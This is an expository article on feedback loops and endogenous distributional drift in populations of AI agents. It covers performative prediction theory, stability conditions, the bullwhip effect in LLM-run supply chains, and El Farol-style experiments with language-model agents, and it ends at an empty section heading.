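# Feedback loops and distributional drift in populations of interacting AI agents

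## How agents' outputs return as their inputs

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that takes in data, makes a decision and acts on it, for instance by placing an order or posting a message. Agents often draw their next data from the same places where these actions leave a record. This creates a feedback loop, in which agents' outputs change the data they later take as input. The data can shift substantially through this loop even when the outside world does not change.

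For example, ten shops might buy one product from the same wholesaler, each using an agent to place its orders. The wholesaler publishes the week's total orders as a sales feed, and every agent treats that total as customer demand. Each agent forecasts a tenth of the total for its own shop, then orders that amount plus any rise in the forecast since last week, so that its reserve stock keeps pace with sales. In an ordinary week, customers buy 10 units at each shop, each shop orders 10, and the feed shows 100. One hot week, customers buy 11 at each shop, each shop reorders 11, and the feed shows 110. Then the weather cools and customers go back to buying 10. The agents now forecast 11, add the rise of one, and order 12. The feed shows 120, so they forecast 12 and order 13, and the total keeps rising by 10 units a week.

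The example is invented and deliberately crude. An agent that also counted its unsold stock would stop sooner. But each agent reads its data correctly, and its rule would be reasonable if the feed recorded customers.

### Drift from outside and drift from within

An agent's input distribution describes which inputs it may receive and how often each occurs. For a shop agent, this includes how often the feed shows 90, 100 or 130. Distributional drift is a change in that distribution over time. It is exogenous when the outside world causes it and endogenous when the agents' own earlier outputs do. In the shop example, the drift during the hot week was exogenous, and all later drift was endogenous.

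In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give a more realistic pair of examples from hospitals. An ageing population changes who arrives whether or not the hospital uses a model, while a triage model may itself change when patients come. The paper also distinguishes covariate shift, where only the inputs change, from concept shift, where the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Both occur in the shops, where the figures rise and a figure of 120, which used to mean brisk trade, now accompanies ordinary trade.

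Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both sources of drift into one formula. It uses a distribution map, the rule D(θ) that gives the data distribution resulting from the deployment of agents with parameters θ. Writing w for the outside world's share, the data in round t follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) · D(θ) + w_t · P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the agents cannot affect. At w_t = 1 all drift is exogenous, and at w_t = 0 the agents' influence accounts for everything. Lee and Zrnic hold that real cases rarely sit at either end. The formula does simplify one thing that matters for the shops: D(θ) depends only on which agents are running now, whereas this week's feed also depends on last week's.

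The two kinds of drift are hard to tell apart in ordinary records, since either could raise a sales figure. An experiment can separate them by holding the outside world fixed. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, using the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next company up the chain. They gave all four roles to language models and repeated the game with the same customer demand. Orders still varied from run to run, and customer demand cannot have caused this variation, which was larger further up the chain and could grow over time within a company.

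In human supply chains, small swings in customer demand become large swings in orders upstream, which researchers have long called the bullwhip effect. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, measured it for three small reasoning models in a similar four-company chain. Compared with the variance of customer demand, the variance of orders was 7 to 25 times as large at the retailer and 13 to 179 times as large at the far end of the chain. A script that passed on each order it received kept the retailer's ratio at 1. This was a pilot with three demand sequences of twelve periods each, and the exact ratios are unreliable because some upstream ratios changed as much as seventeenfold when Amar reran games with identical demand. In the reruns with no failed calls, only the models' random sampling differed, so sampling accounts for any change in those ratios.

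Researchers have long disagreed about whether better agents would cure the bullwhip effect. Hau Lee and colleagues argued in 1997 that rational players produce it too, so companies should change the structure of the supply chain rather than the decision-makers. *Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016), a web copy of their article, lists four causes, starting with the updating of demand forecasts. Croson and Donohue removed all four causes in an experiment, but the effect remained, partly because players failed to count goods already on order. Language models make the same mistake, according to the review of earlier work in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026). Both sides seem partly right. Long and colleagues cut total costs by 70% just by moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Their best set-up, which also shared data between companies and capped orders, had costs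 up to 80% lower than those of student teams, so agents in a feedback loop don't necessarily perform worse than the people they replace.

### Four routes back

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes direct interaction between agents, such as an exchange of messages, from indirect interaction through changes in their surroundings. Dividing indirect interaction further helps in tracing a loop, because what changes, and how soon, varies widely.

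Agents' outputs can return through the **shared environment**, when agents change the stock, prices, free tables or traffic that they later respond to. The delay depends on the environment. In Amar's chain, an order reaches the supplier one period after the agent places it, and the goods arrive two periods after that. Financial markets are much faster. In the flash crash of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), trading algorithms did not start the crash but are widely thought to have contributed to it.

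**Training data.** Agents' outputs enter the next model's training data and so affect its weights. This is usually the slowest route, since someone has to collect the outputs, train on them and deploy the result. If the shops refitted their forecasting model every quarter, the inflated feed would affect its weights a quarter late, and the effect would then persist. The best-known failure on this route is model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety when developers repeatedly train models on model-generated data.

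**Messages.** One agent's text enters another's context, the text a language model reads before it answers. This can affect the second agent's output on its next turn, without any change to its weights. Amar's agents could each post a message of up to 200 characters, which all four agents read in the following period. They mostly shared their own orders, stock and forecasts, so each agent's plans became part of the others' evidence about the market.

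**Stored memory and shared records.** Agents write to logs, notes, databases and document collections, and later look things up there. Each write changes the store, and the new entry can take effect at the next lookup. It keeps its influence until something removes it or pushes it out of view. Each of Amar's agents, for example, received only the last six periods of its company's history with every decision.

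A single disturbance can travel along several feedback routes in turn. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in a telephone network. An agent follows a retrieved maintenance guide and changes the network's configuration, which alters the network's measurements. Engineers fine-tune a fault detector on those measurements. The detector's explanations then change which documents a diagnostic agent cites, and the citations enter the collection from which the first agent retrieves its guides. If service gets worse, an engineer has to work out which link in the loop to cut after every link has changed. The parts of this scenario are all in use separately.

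*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions about people and sorts the feedback loops by the part of the decision-making process that a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
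| Individual | The person | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The measured record of the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely |
| Model | The data for retraining | A lender sees repayment only from applicants it accepted |

These loops can occur in any combination. The individual and feature loops also have adversarial versions, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. The model loop matches the training-data route, and the feature loop nearly matches the one through shared records. The table has no row for messages between agents because the classification describes one decision process acting on a population of people.

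### Loops that confirm and loops that cancel

In a self-reinforcing loop, an output returns as a reason to do more of the same, whatever route it takes. The shops' large orders, for example, return as evidence of large demand. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a similar loop in a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. Visitors do watch the clip, whereas the shops' customers buy less than the agents forecast, even though the feed appears to confirm the forecasts.

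In a self-defeating loop, an output changes the conditions it was based on and so makes itself wrong. For example, when a navigation service warns that a road is congested, drivers take another and the first road empties. Traffic researchers call this overreaction, and *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites observations of it in networks where drivers use routing apps. Stale data make overreaction worse. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) explains that drivers act on travel times that are already out of date and don't reflect what other drivers are deciding at that moment. In that paper's model, congestion disappears if only a fraction of drivers get the information.

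Medical predictions can defeat or fulfill themselves. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a model that flags patients likely to return to hospital with one that predicts death. When the first model flags patients, they get follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital, which makes the prediction look wrong. A prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction looks accurate even though the patient might have survived with treatment.

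Pagan and colleagues warn that a self-reinforcing loop can be stable and a self-defeating loop can be unstable. The first can level off when something saturates, such as the shops' warehouse space, and the second can overshoot in both directions without end. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) show this overshooting in a model where drivers with routing apps keep switching between highways, each time to escape congestion that the previous switch created.

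### Where the idea comes from

According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010), Schlimmer and Granger coined the machine learning term "concept drift" in 1986. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), a later overview, defines it as an unforeseeable change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y). The word "unforeseeable" fits changes that arise independently of the agents better than it fits endogenous drift, which the agents' own outputs cause, because the agents' operators have a record of those outputs.

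In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting is impossible because a published forecast changes the economy it describes. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still be accurate if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1. The forecast is accurate if ŷ = R(ŷ), and at least one such ŷ exists if R is continuous. For example, if announcing that a road will be 80% full leaves it 40% full, and announcing 20% leaves it 70% full, then some forecast between 20% and 80% will come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves the stronger result that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however those predictions influence the data. It also shows that such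 predictions are often undesirable, so accuracy alone is a poor goal.

Sociologists call this influence performativity. Their standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton formula for pricing options. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts, traders adopted the formula, and market prices moved towards what it predicted.

The two traditions met in 2020. Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction, which supplied the distribution map. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, and tested whether learning systems would exploit it. When a crash predictor trained in summer is used in snow, its inputs shift through ordinary drift, whereas a collision alarm that makes drivers brake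 causes the shift itself. That shift is desirable because the alarm is meant to reduce crashes.

### What a population adds

Most of this work has one model or one forecaster in view. With many agents, each one's data depend on what all the others did. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, sets out the order of events in a form that fits the shops as well. First the environment changes by itself. Each agent i then observes its own part of the environment E_t and, drawing on its memory of recent actions, chooses an action b_i. The actions of all N agents together produce the next environment:

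E_{t+1} = g(E_t, {b_1, …, b_N})

An agent's own action is one of the N entries in that list, and the agent can hardly distinguish the other N − 1 from changes in the environment that no agent caused.

Hammond and colleagues write that the actions and adaptations of other agents are a key source of distributional shift, and that methods built for a single agent either ignore this or treat it as exogenous. Other agents can behave in so many ways that training can cover only a few of them. The danger is greatest where interests partly conflict, because an agent that has learned to negotiate against too narrow a range of counterparts may be badly overconfident when the stakes are high. The agents or their designers also have reason to keep adapting to one another, so the distribution may never stay stable for long. In a position paper, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*,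 Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a fictional example in which restaurant-booking agents learn to make phantom reservations and the restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, until fully booked restaurants stand empty even though every agent does its own task flawlessly. They conclude that good performance in this setting depends on the coupled system and not on any one agent, which is also true of the shops.

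This is why testing agents one at a time, which Hammond and colleagues describe as the usual practice, can miss the loop. When a shop agent is tested on last year's sales records, there is no loop because its orders cannot alter the records. A live trial of one agent, with the other nine shops ordering a steady 10, is more realistic but still misleading. If the agent orders 11 once, the feed shows 101, the agent's forecast becomes 10.1, and it orders 10.2. A week later it orders 10.02, and the disturbance has almost disappeared, so a tester would reasonably judge the agent stable. But if all ten shops use the same agent and each gets the same one-unit push, orders climb every week, as they did after the hot spell.

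Monitoring every agent in the live system does not fully close the gap either, if the operator looks at each agent separately. Darbari and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose one fault makes two alarms both sound or both stay silent, with equal probability, while another fault makes exactly one of them sound, with each equally likely. Each alarm sounds half the time under either fault, so someone who studies the alarms one by one can never tell which fault is present. The faults differ only in whether the alarms sound together.

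## When the loop settles, oscillates or runs away

A feedback loop settles when the data that agents produce no longer cause them to change. Whether it settles depends on how strongly the agents affect the data and, in some loops, on how much the agents change each time they see new data. The mathematical study of these loops, called performative prediction, began with a single model retraining on data it had influenced, and much of the theory also applies to many agents.

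### One model that keeps retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the distribution map D(θ) and ask what happens when a developer responds to drift in the usual way, by retraining on the latest data. Their idealised version of this is repeated risk minimization:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Here Z is a data point, ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss (the penalty for error) of model θ on that point, and E is an average over the data that the current model θ_t produces. The next model has the lowest average loss on those data. This step treats the data as fixed, although deploying the new model changes them again. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

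The paper illustrates this with two kinds of coin, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so a more confident prediction makes the coin more lopsided. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Under a model with θ = 0, coins with X = 1 land heads 70% of the time. Retraining on those tosses gives θ = 0.2, which raises the true probability to 74%. Further retraining gives θ = 0.24 and then 0.248, converging to 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coins land heads 75% of the time. This stable model isn't performatively optimal, since θ = ⅓ has a lower loss when the loss includes the model's effect on the coins.

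Retraining doesn't always end so well, and the theorem about when it does needs a limit on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if any two models θ and θ′ satisfy

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The left-hand side is the earth mover's distance between the two data distributions, which is the least work, measured as probability moved times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The right-hand side is ε times the distance between the two models' parameters. So with ε = 0.5, changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most half a unit on average.

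The theorem is that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if ε < γ/β. The other two symbols describe the loss:

- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. If the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at the best model, a large γ means steep sides.
- β, the joint smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.

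The proof traces one change around the loop. If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ, a ratio later papers call ρ. When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable model by at most ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 the distance at least halves every round.

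Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem needs all of its conditions. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the model's influence on the data is. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is the outcome times βθ. If the current θ is positive, the model that minimises loss on the resulting data is −1, and if θ is negative, it is 1. Retraining jumps between these extremes forever, even though a stable model exists at zero. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can move the best model a long way, and retraining can again fail. It can also fail when the loss meets both conditions but ε is at or above γ/β.

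If a small change in the model's predictions can make the data jump, a stable model may not exist. In the paper's example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so every retrained model is as wrong as possible and the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. Jumps like this are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

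### Adding up many agents

A model with a single number in it is enough to show what changes when many agents share the data. Suppose n agents forecast demand for a product and all read the same sales feed. Let b be the demand that the feed would show without them, θ_i the forecast of agent i, and λ_i its influence, meaning how much the observed demand rises when that forecast rises by one unit. The feed then shows

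y = b + λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_nθ_n

After each round every agent closes a fraction α of the gap between its forecast and the feed. This fraction is the update rate, and α = 1 is full retraining on the latest data. Since all the agents move towards the same figure, the difference between any two forecasts shrinks to 1 − α of its size each round, and before long they share one forecast θ. From then on the individual influences matter only through their sum L, the collective influence:

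θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α(b + Lθ_t − θ_t)

The forecast stops moving when θ = b + Lθ, which gives the stable value θ* = b/(1 − L). Subtracting θ* from both sides leaves a rule for the error:

θ_{t+1} − θ* = [1 − α(1 − L)] (θ_t − θ*)

Each round multiplies the error by the number in square brackets, so the loop converges only if that number lies between −1 and 1. It is below 1 only if L is below 1, and above −1 only if α is below 2/(1 − L).

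Suppose b = 100, each agent has an influence of 0.1, and forecasts start at 100 under full retraining. With five agents, L is 0.5 and the forecasts rise to 150, 175 and 187.5 on their way to 200. With nine agents, L is 0.9 and the forecasts settle at 1,000. With ten agents, L is 1, no stable value exists, and the forecasts rise by 100 every round. With eleven agents, L is 1.1 and the growth accelerates, taking the forecasts from 100 to 210, 331 and 464.

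All the agents in this population have equal influence, but each one added raises the settled forecast by more than the last. The first raises it from 100 to 111, the ninth raises it from 500 to 1,000, and with the tenth the forecast never settles. The loop also takes longer to settle as the number of agents approaches ten. Starting from 100, five agents need six rounds to come within 1% of their settled value, while nine agents need 43. An operator watching the nine agents for a few weeks would see steady growth and could easily mistake it for a runaway loop or a real rise in demand.

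Forecasts can be wrong about customers even after the loop settles. With nine agents, every forecast eventually matches the feed exactly, but 900 of the 1,000 units in the feed come from the agents. The ten shops in the earlier example were at the limit, with L = 1 and b = 0, because their feed recorded only orders. At that limit, forecasts based on any total lead to orders that reproduce it, so the shops' small extra orders were enough to keep the total climbing.

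Mixing in data that the agents cannot affect raises the limit. Lee and Zrnic prove that if such data always make up at least a share w of the total, retraining tolerates a sensitivity 1/(1 − w) times as high. In the scalar model, if half of what the eleven agents read comes from a customer survey that always shows 100, their collective influence falls from 1.1 to 0.55, and the forecasts settle at 222 instead of running away.

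### Over-correction and runaway growth

Influence is negative in a self-defeating loop, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers to other roads. Suppose a hundred cars would take a road without a forecast, and thirty agents each have an influence of −0.1. Then L = −3, so every car in the shared forecast keeps three cars away, and the stable forecast is 100/4 = 25. Under full retraining, each round multiplies the error by −3. A forecast of 26 leads to 22 cars, a forecast of 22 leads to 34, and a forecast of 34 would lead to −2. Since the number of cars can't fall below zero, the forecasts then alternate between 0 and 100.

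The agents in this case over-correct, and smaller corrections solve the problem. The limit on α is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5, where the swings neither grow nor shrink. At α = 0.25 the multiplier is zero, and a forecast of 26 goes straight to 25. At smaller values of α, the forecast approaches 25 without overshooting.

Slow updating can't stabilize a loop with L above 1, because the multiplier becomes 1 + α(L − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive α. With eleven agents and α = 0.1, the error grows by 1% a round instead of 10%, so the operator has more time but the loop still runs away. The operator can stop it only by lowering L, either by weakening the agents' effect on the data or by mixing in other data.

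| Agents and influence of each | L | α | Error multiplied by | Result with b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 at 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Settles at 200 |
| 9 at 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | Settles slowly at 1,000 |
| 10 at 0.1 | 1 | any | no stable value | Rises by 100α a round |
| 11 at 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | Runs away |
| 11 at 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | Runs away more slowly |
| 30 at −0.1 | −3 | 1 | −3 | Widening swings |
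| 30 at −0.1 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 | Constant swings |
| 30 at −0.1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | Settles at 25 in one round |

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't separate these two kinds of failure, because ε measures how far the data move but not in which direction. For squared loss, β and γ are equal, and in the scalar model ε is |L|, so the theorem guarantees convergence when L lies between −1 and 1. That condition is exact for full retraining. The paper's guarantee for retraining in small steps, by gradient descent, requires an even smaller ε, although in the scalar model small enough steps converge for any negative L. The guarantee can't reflect this benefit because it must also hold for positive L, where small steps don't help.

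### Players with their own models and data

Real agents may make different forecasts and receive different data. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a game among n players. Each player i chooses a model θ_i and receives data from a distribution D_i(θ_1, …, θ_n) that depends on everyone's choice. The paper's examples include mapping apps whose forecasts jointly determine travel times, and ride-hailing companies whose prices affect each other's demand.

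A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of models in which each player's model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce. It differs from a Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which each player also accounts for how changing its own model would shift the data. Players who only retrain move toward the stable equilibrium because retraining ignores that shift.

If each player's loss depends only on its own model and data, the condition for repeated retraining to converge is

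ρ = √( Σ_i (β_i ε_i / γ_i)² ) < 1

where ε_i, β_i and γ_i are the same three quantities as before, now measured for player i. Every round then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most ρ. Each player adds a positive term to the sum, so the condition gets harder to meet as players join, even if each of them would be perfectly stable alone.

The formula agrees with the scalar model when influences are equal. Take five agents with influences of 0.1 each and squared loss. Raising all five forecasts by one moves them a distance of √5 and shifts the data by 0.5, so each ε_i is 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. The square root of the sum of their squares is ρ = 0.5, which equals L. When influences differ, the condition can be stricter than necessary. Two agents with influences of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, and full retraining settles them within two rounds, yet ρ is exactly 1. So ρ below 1 guarantees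 convergence, while ρ above 1 means only that the loop might not converge.

### From stability to chaos

In the linear model, a loop that over-corrects swings ever more widely. If the agents' parameters are bounded, the swings can't grow forever, and the behaviour may become chaotic instead. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove this can happen when n agents all predict the same outcome. Each agent assigns a weight to each feature of the data, with its weights adding up to 1, and the agents' combined predictions push the outcome the other way. This corresponds to negative L, though the paper writes the influence as a positive number and puts the minus sign in the formula for the outcome.

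The agents learn by exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the current error and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η corresponds to α. Piliouras and Yu show that under mild conditions the agents converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough relative to their influences. They also prove that, for two features and a common learning rate, each learning rate has a carrying capacity, a level of collective influence beyond which the system is chaotic.

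Chaos here is meant in Li and Yorke's sense. The system has cycles of every possible length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points where the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. In practice, a tiny difference in where the agents start makes their later predictions impossible to foresee, although nothing in the model is random.

The paper's simulation is simple enough to follow by hand. All agents start alike, so a single number p, the weight on the first feature, describes the whole population. The stable value is 0.7, and p changes by the rule

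p_{t+1} = p_t / (p_t + (1 − p_t) e^{u(p_t − 0.7)}), with u = 20η(1 − L)

where L has the sign used in the scalar model. With L = −14 and η = 0.05, a population that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and it never settles. The simulated chaos persists when the agents estimate their errors from small noisy samples.

Close to the stable value, this rule multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 − L), which is the scalar model's formula with 4.2η in place of α. At η = 0.05, the agents therefore stop converging to the stable value once L falls below about −8.5. If each agent has an influence of −0.1, 85 agents still settle but adding an 86th makes them oscillate, well before L reaches the simulated value of −14. A learning rate a tenth as large would raise the limit to about 940 agents. Lower learning rates therefore allow more agents, but any fixed rate eventually becomes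 too high if total influence keeps growing with the number of agents. If the agents instead share a fixed total influence, as funds might divide a fixed pool of capital, L stays the same and adding agents does not make the loop less stable.

### How far newer work relaxes the conditions

The original conditions are hard to check because a developer rarely knows the distribution map. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) drops the smoothness constant β and measures sensitivity directly. During retraining, its algorithm records the ratio of the change in each player's loss gradient to the change in the joint decision, and takes the largest ratio as that player's sensitivity, ε̂_i. Retraining converges if γ > √(Σ_i ε̂_i²), where γ now measures the curvature of the whole game. If the condition fails,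 the algorithm changes the players' losses to raise γ. In simulations of prediction platforms, crude oil trading and ride-hailing, it converged faster and with lower losses than five earlier methods.

This approach is more practical, but it adds less generality than "arbitrary" in the title suggests. The game must still have strong curvature, and the measured sensitivity covers only the region that retraining has visited. Raising γ can also bias the forecasts. In the scalar model, a penalty on large forecasts can in effect divide every retrained forecast by 1.25. The ten agents that never settled before now settle at 400, but the feed then shows 500, so each forecast stays 20% too low. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularization of this kind may eliminate the equilibria that were worth finding.

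Their main result is that the condition can barely be relaxed if the goal is still a single stable model. Once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding such a model to a precision that matches the excess is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers expect no efficient algorithm. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that interact within bounds, whereas with one parameter the solution is just b/(1 − L).

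Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by requiring only a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The developer deploys a model chosen at random from all those that training has produced so far. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the mixture generates. They prove that any no-regret algorithm produces such a mixture. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data it receives.

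The proof needs bounded losses but puts no limit on how the data respond. It covers any number of players, and an analogous result holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, as the shops' feed did. Retraining on the latest data alone doesn't qualify, because in the example where the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, it has a loss of 1 every round, while a constant prediction of ½ would have had a loss of ¼. Retraining on all the data so far qualifies, and its predictions approach ½. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), also by the same two authors, studies how to find stable mixtures with as few deployments as possible, including when ρ is far above 1.

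Farina and Perdomo conclude that common learning algorithms naturally prevent runaway feedback. That seems too strong if "runaway" has its ordinary meaning. If the eleven agents with L = 1.1 can't forecast more than 10,000 units, their forecasts climb to 10,000 and stay there, because the feed then shows 11,100 and 10,000 is the closest forecast they can make. This outcome is stable by the formal definition and satisfies the theorem, although real demand is still 100.

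The theorem doesn't contradict the chaos result either, because Piliouras and Yu keep the learning rate fixed, whereas the guarantees for gradient descent are for rates that shrink over time. Shrinking the rate is also the remedy for over-correction in the scalar model.

### Language models competing for a limited resource

All of this assumes agents that follow a known update rule. Language-model agents may react less regularly to the same numbers, and a game about a crowded bar can be used to observe how they behave. The economist Brian Arthur invented it after evenings at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe with 60 seats. People want to go only if the bar won't be too full, and they use past attendance to decide. Any forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong, because if everyone expects a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation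 using Agent-based Models* (2013) reports that Arthur's simulated customers, each with a few personal rules for predicting attendance, still filled the bar to capacity on average. It concludes that loops of this kind need agents with differing beliefs.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents play a version of this game for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents used small language models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, with 124 to 410 million parameters). In each round an agent's model received the last ten attendance counts as a string of digits and gave probabilities for the next digit. From these a program worked out q, the model's probability that attendance would stay within capacity. The agent then tried for the resource with probability

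pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If attendance stayed within capacity, those who had tried gained a point and the others lost one. If it went over, the scores were reversed.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, using 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity for levels 3 to 5 and calculations for the other two.

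| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Coin flips that try with probability capacity ÷ number of agents |
| 2 | Identical models whose dispositions adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, and agents also sense one another and form groups |

More sophisticated agents did worse when capacity was below about half the number of agents. In that range, level 1 agents overloaded the resource least and level 2 agents most. With room for only one agent, level 5 agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, while the formula for level 1 gives 26%. When capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents, the ranking reversed, and level 4 and 5 agents hardly ever overloaded the resource.

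Johnson attributes the pattern to herding. A group of k agents that act together adds k² to the variance of attendance, so a group of seven adds 49. At level 5, the agents usually formed two opposed groups of three and left one agent on its own, which adds 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. In a version with fifteen agents, forming groups cut overload by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population and raised it by about 9 points when capacity was 67%.

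A simpler explanation for much of the result may be that the agents try about half the time, regardless of how much room there is. Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so if all the models give the same q, the followers and the contrarians cancel out and the expected attendance is 3.5 whatever q is. Seven fair coins would also average 3.5, and they would overload a capacity of one in 94% of rounds and a capacity of five in only 6%, which is not far from what levels 4 and 5 did. Trying half the time would therefore explain the reversal near one half. Johnson reports that attendance at level 5 stayed around three or four even when there was room for more, so the low overload came with unused capacity. The comparison also favours level 1, whose coins are set using the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents know.

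In the scalar model, opposed dispositions bring L close to zero. The loop is then stable, but the resource still overloads because attendance settles at a level unrelated to capacity.

To check whether weak models caused the failure, Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models. Three or four agents saw the last five to ten attendance counts and, this time, knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by fair coin flips would do so in 31.25%.

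The gap between language models and coins is large, but the gap between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that model size matters. Mori and Johnson caution that the 43 runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness was added to their choices. Personality made a large difference. With three agents and room for one, a cautious population overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, a contrarian one in 70%, and an optimistic one in 89%. A population told that patterns repeat overloaded it in 81% of rounds. A slightly different mix of personalities could easily produce the 19-point gap that the paper attributes to model size.

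The figures for individual agents add to the doubt. There is room for two, so at least three of the four agents must try in every overloaded round. An overload rate of 72.5% therefore means that the average agent was part of an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But the paper assigns 19 of the 20 agents from its large-model runs with four players to a cluster where the average is 21%, and the two figures can't both describe the same runs.

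Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and so move together. Their data fit better with agents that barely respond to the loop, since the agents mostly kept asking for a resource that the record showed to be full. Nearly half of all agents across the 43 runs asked for it in about 85% of rounds, and three of them asked every time and never got it. In the runs where all agents had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated, with the paper's diversity measure implying a typical correlation of about 0.14 even among the contrarians. If the agents were over-correcting together, they would all ask, all stay away and then all ask again, so their choices would be highly correlated.

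Letting agents talk doesn't obviously fix this. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), twenty language-model agents could message each other, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson's summary. Attendance was further from capacity in most of Mori and Johnson's own runs, but the set-ups differ too much for a fair comparison.

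None of these experiments measured L or α, so they can't yet confirm or refute the theory's thresholds. A direct test would add one to the recorded attendance that the agents read and count how many of them change their decisions. Repeating the test with larger populations would show whether collective influence grows with the number of agents, as the chaos result requires, or whether differences between agents limit it.

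## Loops through training data

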